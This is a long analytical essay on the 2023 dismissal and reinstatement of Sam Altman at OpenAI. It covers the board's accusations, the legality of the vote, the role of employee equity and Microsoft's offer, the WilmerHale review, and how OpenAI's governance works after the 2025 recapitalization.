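The third set of accusations concerns safety approvals. Toner said on the same podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The closest sworn evidence comes from Murati. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Sutskever's memo contained the same story, about GPT-4 Turbo, but he had heard it from Murati. He had not asked Jason Kwon,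 the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the model eventually went through the review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags.

Murati's testimony is direct evidence of what Altman told an officer, but does not prove he told the directors the same thing. Altman answered that he had been trying only to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity". The safety board's records and Kwon's own account would be better evidence than anyone's recollection of a conversation.

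The last accusation is that Altman misled directors about one another. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. She said on the podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. According to press accounts, he told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go, which McCauley had not said. People familiar with Altman's view told reporters that he had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

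Sutskever's deposition gives some support to both sides. He testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it, and that he found the article close to obviously inappropriate. Altman was therefore not alone in wanting her to leave. A chief executive may properly object to a director who criticises the company in print, but inventing another director's opinion would have been improper. Toner's departure could also have protected Altman's position, because if an ally of his had replaced her, a vote to dismiss him would have split three to three and failed.

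### The vote and the announcement

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document on November 16 that ended Altman's employment and named Murati as interim chief executive, according to Field's account of the trial exhibits. Brockman described the events of November 17 in a public post that evening. Sutskever had texted Altman the night before, asking to talk at noon. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and they told him he was fired. A few minutes later Brockman learned that he had lost his own board seat, and he resigned from the company the same day.

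Microsoft, the largest investor, had hardly more warning. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, at 11:44 that morning to ask for five minutes on something extremely urgent, according to trial exhibits reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*.

The only reason given in the announcement, published as OpenAI (2023), was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no example. They also wrote that the decision followed a "deliberative review process" and that Brockman would step down as chairman but remain at the company. In a second statement that Sunday, which Field quotes, they said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, again without saying what he had hidden.

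### Was the dismissal lawful?

Keeping the plan to remove Altman secret was probably lawful. Joseph Adlerstein won his case over a secret plan because he had enough votes to remove the directors who were planning it. Altman had one of six board votes and could not have removed any director, even with Brockman's vote. With advance notice, he could only have tried to change a director's mind. That might well have worked, since one defection would have produced a tie, but the Delaware cases protect a legal power to stop the board, not a chance to persuade it.

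A board acting without a meeting normally needs every director's signature, and only four of the six directors signed this document. The removal may still have been valid because the board governed a nonprofit. If a charity's directors are also its only members, a majority of the members can remove a director by written consent, without a meeting. The four could therefore have acted as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, then acted as the remaining board to dismiss Altman as CEO. These are default rules, which OpenAI's charter or bylaws could have changed. Altman and Brockman negotiated instead of suing over the procedure, so no judge had to decide whether it was valid.

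The board did not need to prove that Altman had lied, and it is hard to call its decision grossly negligent. The directors could rely in good faith on a long memo from the chief scientist and complaints from the chief technology officer, even though some of the material was second-hand and later seemed weak.

Whether Altman breached his own duty of candour depends on which accusations are true. If he knowingly told directors that a model had passed a review when it had not, he would clearly have breached that duty, because the information was plainly material and they were relying on it. Hiding his ownership of the fund would resemble John Haley's silence about his pay proposal, though the case is weaker if Altman stood to gain nothing. Falsely reporting McCauley's opinion would also have been serious, because a court could have undone a vote against Toner that relied on it. His silence about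 ChatGPT is the hardest to turn into a legal claim, because nobody has shown that he profited from it or that it harmed the company.

### Did the board act well?

Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. The events of that weekend support him. The directors appointed Murati on Friday. According to Sutskever, who testified under oath but from memory two years later, they then discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more open to it, and that the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. On Sunday night the directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.

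The directors had reason to keep the inquiry small. Every interview raised the risk that Altman would hear of it, and he could have ended the matter by winning over one director. The directors also could not safely use the company's lawyers, because Altman and Brockman could normally see their advice.

That reason lapsed on Friday afternoon, once Altman knew. The directors could then have published two or three specific examples, or at least given them to the executives whose support they needed. They may have feared a defamation suit, or wanted to protect the people who had confided in them. The second concern was a real difficulty because the best witness, Murati, would not speak up. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to its decision. Murati had told the directors that she did not want to be interim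 chief executive unless they could make the decision look legitimate. Each side was waiting for the other to justify the decision, and the board was careless to announce Murati's appointment before settling this.

The directors did not persuade the executives either. Sutskever testified that when the executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Fortune (2023) reports that a lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once, a claim that is hard to reconcile with a charity director's duty to its purpose. Toner's answer was legally sound, since a charity may have to let its business fail. But she was speaking to people whose jobs and savings depended on that business, and she had not shown them why letting it fail might be necessary.

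### The settlement of November 21

Murati texted Scott at 9:33 on the evening of November 21 that the two sides had reached an agreement. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of Bret Taylor as chairman, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, so D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to remain. Altman and Brockman went back to running the company but did not immediately regain their board seats. Microsoft received a non-voting observer on the board, and Taylor promised an independent review in messages that OpenAI published.

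By then most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which did more than any argument about candour to bring about the settlement. Altman testified that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and a stable new one that "would work with me" took over. Musk's lawyer pressed him in court on whether Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also had a say in choosing the new directors. The texts show that Nadella took part in the negotiations. On November 19 Altman wrote to Murati that D'Angelo wanted until the end of the day and that "satya and i said that doesn't work".

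The directors had just dismissed Altman for misleading them, yet he was able to make their departure a condition of his return. He did not have full control over the new board's membership, since D'Angelo remained and Altman at first had no seat.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and on December 8, 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events around the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including one with Sutskever. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

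WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal, and that the announcement of November 17 had accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. It also found that the directors had not been worried about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told its investors, customers and partners. The directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

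Some of these findings are less favourable to Altman than they sound. A board may be free either to dismiss a chief executive or to keep him, which leaves open whether dismissing him was a good decision. The finding that the directors were not worried about unsafe products is also compatible with their complaint that he had misinformed them about safety procedures. However, the lack of a full inquiry casts doubt on the directors' public claim to have followed a "deliberative review process".

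The public has never seen the full report. According to OODA Loop (2024), OpenAI released only the summary, which does not cover whether Altman told the truth about the fund, the safety approvals or his fellow directors. The interview records are also private, and when Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in 2025, they had still not received his memo about Brockman.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under a settlement whose main term was Altman's return, so a damning result would have forced them to reopen that settlement within months. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the review to judge its quality. Publishing the findings in full would have been the easiest way to answer doubts about the review.

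The board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. It also elected three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, bringing the board to seven members. OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. A hotline might have brought the complaints to the directors earlier and reduced the need for one executive to secretly collect screenshots from another.

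### Competing readings

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still disagree, three years later, about what happened. The view that Altman controlled what the directors knew has the most support in sworn testimony. Piedmont Exedra lists Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had worked with him in different positions, as witnesses who testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. The public evidence does not include a document in which Altman tells the directors something he demonstrably knew to be false. Comparing board papers with the safety board's records could reveal one, or could show that Altman had simply been careless.

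Hardly anyone disputes that the board explained Altman's removal badly, but it is much less certain that a better explanation would have made the removal last. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she texted Altman on November 19 that the directors had walked her through their reasons. She was still the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Sutskever, who had written the memo, also signed, and he testified that he did so to keep the company from falling apart. The case against the board's silence would be stronger if colleagues who knew none of the details had later said that specific examples would have changed their minds.

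The remaining view is that colleagues had fallen out. Taylor described the affair to reporters as "simply a breakdown in trust", and Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Sutskever's memo also included a personal grievance, that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. But deception can break trust as easily as a quarrel can, so Taylor's description is consistent with either.

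Murati wrote down her complaints in September 2022, and Sutskever said he was thinking about removal by late that year. Toner's article came out in October 2023, so the row over it cannot have started the affair, although it may have hastened the vote. If records showed that the three independent directors first questioned Altman's candour before that October, the dismissal would look much less like a response to his move against Toner.

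## Employee equity and the threat to leave

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they gave way and reinstated him because nearly everyone who worked for the company was threatening to leave. No court or shareholder vote overturned the dismissal.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. One of their examples is a board and its managers. In their model, the board finds out which project is best with probability E, and the managers do so with probability e. An informed board chooses the project it prefers. An uninformed board approves whatever informed managers recommend, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The managers therefore decide with probability (1 − E)e. If the board is informed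 20% of the time and the managers 90%, the managers decide 72% of the time, even though the board could always overrule them.

This explains a chief executive's everyday power, but not what happened in November 2023, when four directors overruled Altman, believing they knew enough to do so. Aghion and Tirole leave resignations out of their basic model because no decision in it makes the subordinate worse off than having no project at all. They add that the freedom to quit matters when the superior's choice could do the subordinate great harm. OpenAI's staff believed they were in that situation.

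*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) offers a better explanation of how staff could defeat a board. It argues that power in a company comes from controlling access to critical resources as well as from owning assets. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) gives an example. Investors in the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi disliked its direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients followed. They had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him.

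Rajan and Zingales think the agency's directors should have acted much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. By leaving those choices to management, the directors had also given it the power that came with them.

A board that owns a factory keeps it when the manager leaves, but OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to its technology. In texts from the trial exhibits, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Altman told Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, that if the effort to win the company back failed, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip".

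### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits up to a cap. The company was losing money, so in practice staff could get cash for their units only when it allowed outside investors to buy them.

One of these sales was close to completion when the board dismissed Altman. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading it at a valuation of about $86 billion, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. HRKatha puts the company's value that April at about $28 billion, so the units had roughly tripled in price in seven months. By the day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information they expected the sale to fail or the price to fall.

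The sale was fairly small. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, or possibly more. That is a little over 1% of the company, or about $1.3 million for each of its 770 employees. Even if the directors had waited a month for the sale to close, staff would still have had most of their wealth tied up in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and their unvested equity, which employees lose if they leave before a set date. That averages about $32 million a person, though senior staff surely held far more than junior staff.

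To tie skilled people to a company, Rajan and Zingales recommend equity that vests slowly. At OpenAI, equity tied staff to the company's value, which many of them thought depended on Altman. It therefore gave them a reason to oppose the directors.

### The letter and Microsoft's offer

Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers left after Greg Brockman did on the Friday evening, before there was any letter. In an email that weekend, quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

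By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. On Sunday evening Murati told Altman that the directors had chosen a new chief executive. He asked whether the team should now send the board a letter, and she said it would not matter because "They don't care if everyone quits". Shortly before midnight she agreed to a proposal from Altman, and he suggested "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join".

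Altman therefore helped organise the campaign for his own return. Staff were offering to resign and a letter was under discussion hours earlier, so he did not create the discontent behind it. But the board would have been partly wrong to treat the letter as its employees' independent judgement.

Murati texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at 1:16 on Monday morning to check a sentence promising every OpenAI employee a job at the new subsidiary "with the same compensation". She told him that the organisers were removing the sentence from the public letter and would pass it on privately. Nadella confirmed the promise at 7:10. In an exchange with Scott that had begun at 4:07, Murati reported nearly 500 signatures, so hundreds of people had apparently signed before Nadella put the promise in writing. The public saw employees willing to give up their jobs, but did not know that Microsoft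 had promised to match their pay.

The letter demanded that the remaining directors resign and reinstate Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The directors were still willing to test whether the staff would leave.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, later testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella explained that he did not want recruiters to hire away the employees or Altman to start a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said,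 according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

On November 21 Microsoft's executives were also screening candidates for OpenAI's board. When Altman texted to ask whether one candidate was acceptable, Nadella replied "No". Scott answered another suggestion with "Strong strong no". Bret Taylor, who became chairman, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Both accounts can be true, because the old directors still had formal authority and used it to install a board that Altman and Microsoft would accept.

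### One employee's choice

Suppose an employee has units worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation, with $0.8 million vested and $1.2 million unvested. If the board refuses to give way but most colleagues stay, the units keep 80% of their value. If most colleagues leave, the units keep 20%. An employee who leaves keeps the vested units and loses the rest. An ordinary new job comes with $0.5 million of equity, while Microsoft replaces the full $1.2 million.

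| The employee's choice | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | $1.60 million | $0.40 million |
| Take an ordinary job elsewhere | $1.14 million | $0.66 million |
| Go to Microsoft on matched terms | $1.84 million | $1.36 million |

Without Microsoft's offer, the employee does better by leaving only if most colleagues leave too. With these figures, an employee would need to think a mass departure is at least 64% likely before choosing to leave. Everyone else is making the same guess, so a threat to resign may collapse as soon as people doubt one another. With the offer, the employee does better by leaving whatever the others do, so the directors have much less reason to hope that the staff will back down.

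The letter did not commit anyone to leave, so signing it is a separate decision. If Altman returns, the employee's units are worth the full $2 million, $640,000 more than the employee would have at Microsoft after a mass departure. But one signature among 770 barely changes the chance of his return. If it adds a tenth of a percentage point, signing is worth $640 to the employee. Refusing could cost far more. If there is a 60% chance that Altman returns, and being one of the few who did not support him would then do $50,000 of damage to the employee's career, refusing costs $30,000 on average.

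The figures are invented, and they would change if the units lost more value or the offer were less generous. But unless a single signature has a real effect on the outcome, equity better explains why staff wanted the board to give way, and why their threat was believable, than why any particular person signed.

### Why so many signed

The best evidence of loyalty to Altman and Brockman comes from the researchers who resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. They took a real risk, but there were only a handful of them. The other signatures are weaker evidence of loyalty, since signing did not commit anyone to leave.

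The evidence that money drove the threat is mostly about motive, since staff had a large sum at stake and a sale in doubt. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report in which current and former employees said they did not want to move to Microsoft because of possible financial losses and its bureaucratic culture. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, adds that one former employee called the plan to join Microsoft a bluff. That may well be right, and it is compatible with the calculation above, because people give up more than money when they change employers. The directors could not safely test whether the threat was a bluff, because they would have lost the company if it was real.

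Fear for the company is hard to separate from fear for the value of its units. Sutskever, who signed the letter to save the company, called his change of mind "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He had voted against Altman despite holding a stake that Calcalist reports was worth about $5 billion two years later, but he had not expected the dismissal to endanger that stake. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a blog post that quotes his testimony, records that he did not expect employees "to feel strongly either way".

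Pressure from colleagues probably accounts for some of the last signatures. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pushed to sign, and people familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides. A commenter in the online discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* suggested that nobody would want to be on a short public list of people who did not like the boss, but admitted having no data. Because 97% signed, there were too few refusals to tell whether people with large stakes behaved differently from people with small ones.

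The signatories complained in the letter about how the board had dismissed Altman. This supports the view that the directors' silence turned people against them, though Murati knew their reasons and signed anyway. The silence may have done more damage at Microsoft. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. If they had persuaded him, he might still have offered Altman a job, but he would have had less reason to offer one to all of OpenAI's staff.

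No single motive fits all 747 people. Loyalty best explains the first to resign, and pressure probably explains some of the last to sign. For most of the others, concern for the company and concern for their own money were both reasons to sign. The directors could have addressed both concerns by arranging beforehand for the share sale to go ahead and for a successor whom senior researchers trusted.

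### Exit agreements

Equity also influenced what people said after leaving OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose units that had already vested. The agreement barred people from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

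Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their units and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

A director who doubts a chief executive's honesty would benefit from talking to former executives, who no longer need the chief executive's approval. But under these agreements, former executives still had a good deal to lose, because OpenAI could cancel their units or exclude them from the next sale. Nobody has shown that a former employee refused to speak to the directors in 2023 for this reason. However, much of those directors' evidence was second-hand, so they badly needed other witnesses. Agreements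 of this kind cannot lawfully stop people from reporting crimes to the authorities, but most of the complaints about Altman did not concern crimes.

The agreements also limited what the public learned. They were still in force in December 2023, when former employees talked to Business Insider about the letter. Others with criticisms had a financial reason to stay silent, which makes the surviving evidence about the staff's motives less reliable.

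The clause could also have made it harder for staff to walk out. In the example, an employee who moved to Microsoft and forfeited the vested units would have $1.2 million, while one who stayed would have $1.6 million if most colleagues stayed too. The decision to leave would again depend on what everyone else did. The directors do not seem to have considered using the clause this way, and it would have been a harsh way for a charity to treat its own staff.

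### When people left and the chief executive stayed

Staff departures have usually not threatened Altman's position. Anthropic began with a group of employees who left OpenAI and thought it was not taking safety seriously enough, as Bond recounts in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*. Altman remained chief executive after they left. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team working on controlling very powerful AI. Murati left that September.

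By late August 2026, more than a dozen leaders had left OpenAI that year, including the chief operating officer and the head of marketing, according to 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026). Some left because of health problems and others after losing responsibilities in Altman's reorganisation, so the departures are not evidence of a revolt.

People who leave separately make no joint demand, and each departure removes someone who might have complained to the board. Those who keep their equity also gain if the company does well under the chief executive they left. Sutskever's stake grew by about $2 billion in the six months to May 2026.

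The letter of November 2023 worked because nearly all staff threatened to leave at once, for the same employer and with the same demand. A popular chief executive can organise that more easily than dissatisfied staff can, because the chief executive knows everyone, can speak to the heads of other companies as an equal and can tell staff which company to join. Staff could in principle use the same threat to force a chief executive out. If Murati and the senior researchers had told the board that they would leave unless Altman left, his position would have been very weak.

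### Staff holdings in 2026 and the effect of a listing

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its stock when it listed in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million each. However, the seven co-founders each kept a stake of about $23 billion. If the estimate includes them, the other employees held about $71 billion, an average of $13 million each. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. The founders sold about $280 million each, little more than 1% of their stakes.

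No comparable public figure exists for OpenAI. The 2025 restructuring replaced the profit-sharing arrangements with ordinary equity and left the OpenAI Foundation with 26% and Microsoft with 27%. The other 47% belonged to current and former staff and to outside investors. That share would be worth about $400 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, but this is only an upper limit on what the staff own, and later fundraising has probably reduced it. Brockman acknowledged at the trial that he alone has about $30 billion, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

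A stock-market listing should weaken the barrier that OpenAI's directors faced. Once staff can sell shares on any trading day, dismissing the chief executive cannot cancel the one sale they were counting on. Over several years, many of them will sell part of their holdings and have less money at stake in who runs the company. Directors would also see within minutes how investors judged a dismissal, and if the share price held up, staff would find it harder to claim that the company was about to collapse.

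A stock market listing can also increase the pressure on a board. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if Anthropic made safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to press it to change course. He also thinks founders and employees could ally against the company's trust. Staff with large liquid holdings can afford to resign without another job, so their threats to leave may be more believable than those of staff who must wait for the next private sale. If investors expect a mass departure, the share price will fall as much as the private valuation would have.

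The size of employees' holdings now helps the board. If half of the $232 billion at Anthropic has yet to vest, a rival repeating Microsoft's offer would need $116 billion, more than four times Microsoft's estimate in 2023. Very few companies could raise that over a weekend. A rival could still hire fifty key researchers, which might be nearly as damaging, but the rest of the staff would then have to decide whether to stay without an offer of their own.

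On balance, a listing probably weakens the barrier, but only gradually. In the first months, when staff still hold most of their shares, a board would face nearly the same problem that OpenAI's board did. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans. Until it lists, its staff will still depend largely on share sales that the company arranges, and dismissing an executive could put the next sale in doubt.

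## OpenAI's charitable parent since the 2025 recapitalization

The board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 governed both OpenAI's charity and its business. Since October 28, 2025, each has had its own board, though most directors sit on both. Dismissing the chief executive now takes six of the eight votes that count on the company's board, and directors who fall short can try to remove the chief executive through the charity's board.

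### What the Foundation owns and controls

In the recapitalization, investors and staff exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says Altman reportedly took none. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of Group, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant to buy more shares later at a set price. The warrant pays off only if Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

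According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the charity's stake under the old structure was reportedly about 2%, so it stood to gain mainly from profits above the cap. Its 26% stake now gives it far more from modest success and less financial reason to take large risks. But critics object that the warrant still gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

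A 26% stake would not let the Foundation choose a board. Its control comes from Class N stock, a special class of shares that only the Foundation holds. OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025). As long as the Foundation keeps this stock, only its board can appoint Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

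- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or create new shares that vote for directors, apart from some issues of Class B stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder more than others.

Other shareholders cannot appoint directors. But according to Not For Private Gain, which cites Group's charter, they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. On a board of nine, that means three directors, and the Foundation would choose their replacements.

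Even those removals would be difficult. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, just over 90% of the remaining shares must vote for it. Microsoft held about 27% when the recapitalization closed, so no removal that the Foundation opposed could have succeeded without Microsoft's votes. The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September, which is about 23% of the company at its $852 billion valuation.

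OpenAI first considered special voting rights as a takeover defence. In February 2025, while Elon Musk's group was bidding for the charity's assets, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company might grant these rights to fend him off. The Financial Times noted at the time that companies commonly use such rights to entrench founders. At OpenAI the charity holds them instead of Altman, so they protect whoever has a majority on its board.

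### Who would have to vote to dismiss the chief executive

The nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, AIPressRoom's copy of a Wired article, explains that they could do so without notice or cause. These rules make it more likely that four of the six directors, a majority, acted validly when they removed Altman and Greg Brockman from the board in November 2023.

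Group's board now appoints the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two thirds of its nonemployee directors to dismiss him, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk and so had an interest in making the change look important. He had little room to exaggerate, however, because a voting threshold is easy to check.

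Since July 2026 Group has had nine directors. Altman is the only employee among them. The others are:

- Bret Taylor, the chairman;
- Adam D'Angelo, the only director left from the 2023 board apart from Altman;
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, who joined in 2024;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor;
- David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank;
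- Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY.

Two thirds of eight is 5.33, so a dismissal takes six votes, and three directors can prevent it.

With all nine directors voting, Altman's opponents would need five votes for an ordinary majority, and they need one more vote under the new rule to dismiss him. At a full meeting of the seven-member board that adopted the rule, both rules required four votes. The new rule would have made a dismissal easier on the 2023 board, because Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were all employees and two of the three independent directors could have dismissed Altman. The makeup of the board therefore matters at least as much as the threshold.

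Directors who cannot find six votes on Group's board could turn to the Foundation, which has eleven directors. Nine of them are Group's directors, including Altman. The other two are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If four of Group's eight outside directors wanted Altman to go and the other four wanted him to stay, his opponents would fail on Group's board. But if Kolter and Christiano agreed with them, they would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes and could replace two of Altman's supporters on Group's board with people who share their view. They would then have six of the eight outside directors, enough to dismiss him.

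This assumes that the Foundation still decides by ordinary majority, as it did under the 2016 bylaws, and that Altman gets no warning. He votes on the Foundation's board unless its conflict rules exclude him, and if warned, he would need to win over only one of the six to stop the plan.

| | November 2023 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who decide on dismissal | The nonprofit's six, including Altman | Group's eight outside directors |
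| Votes needed | Four | Six |
| Allies the chief executive needs to survive | Two, one of them Brockman | Three |
| Who can replace those directors | The same board | The Foundation's board, with six votes of eleven |
| Investors' power over directors | None | Removal of up to a third a year by a two-thirds vote |

A vote by shareholders could at most take away Altman's seat as a director. They have no power to dismiss him as chief executive.

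### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to leave its nonprofit with charitable projects but no control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Jennings as the legal representative of the charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the final plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

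Under the most important one, which is in Group's charter, Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders or anyone else. On all other matters they weigh shareholders' interests against the mission, as in any public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering subjects such as lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

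It is unclear whether the rule would apply to dismissing a chief executive. Suppose the directors learn that Altman concealed a failed safety test, and bankers warn them that dismissing him would halve the company's value. If the dismissal counts as a safety issue, the directors must ignore the warning. If it counts as an ordinary personnel matter, they may consider it. The commitment covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which is broad enough to include the dismissal, but no court has interpreted it. A director who wants to act would benefit from having the safety committee make the first finding, because the rule expressly covers everything that committee decides.

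When the Safety and Security Committee was formed in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). That September the board gave it authority to oversee how the company develops and releases its models. The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep it as a committee of the Foundation. It can now order safety measures, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, currently Kolter, cannot be a director of Group but may attend all meetings of Group's board and its committees.

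The committee's right to approve Group's safety decisions comes from an unpublished contract between Group and the Foundation. OpenAI must send California a copy of any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after the change. It must also give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the state has no veto.

Other commitments require most of Group's directors to be independent and allow only independent directors to sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Group's own board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that Nubank and BNY are such significant customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, so Vélez and Vince may have a conflict of interest.

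The California memorandum also gives the state a regular view of the company. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people at Group every quarter. Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to:

- a change of control of Group;
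- a change to Group's mission;
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Neither state's published list includes the vote needed to dismiss the chief executive. If Group raised that threshold from two thirds to three quarters, it could argue that the Class N stock kept all its rights, since the Foundation could still replace the directors. Group might then be able to make the change without the Foundation's approval or 21 days' notice.

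If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, the state can take it to court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent. Both attorneys general supervise charities, so in principle they could also challenge the Foundation for keeping Group directors who undermine the mission. In practice they would need to know what the directors had known and decided, which a quarterly meeting with executives might not reveal.

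### A board that supervises itself

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on Group's board in September 2026. Both attorneys general had required a second Foundation-only director, besides Kolter, within a year of the recapitalization, by October 28, 2026. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September. He attends Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

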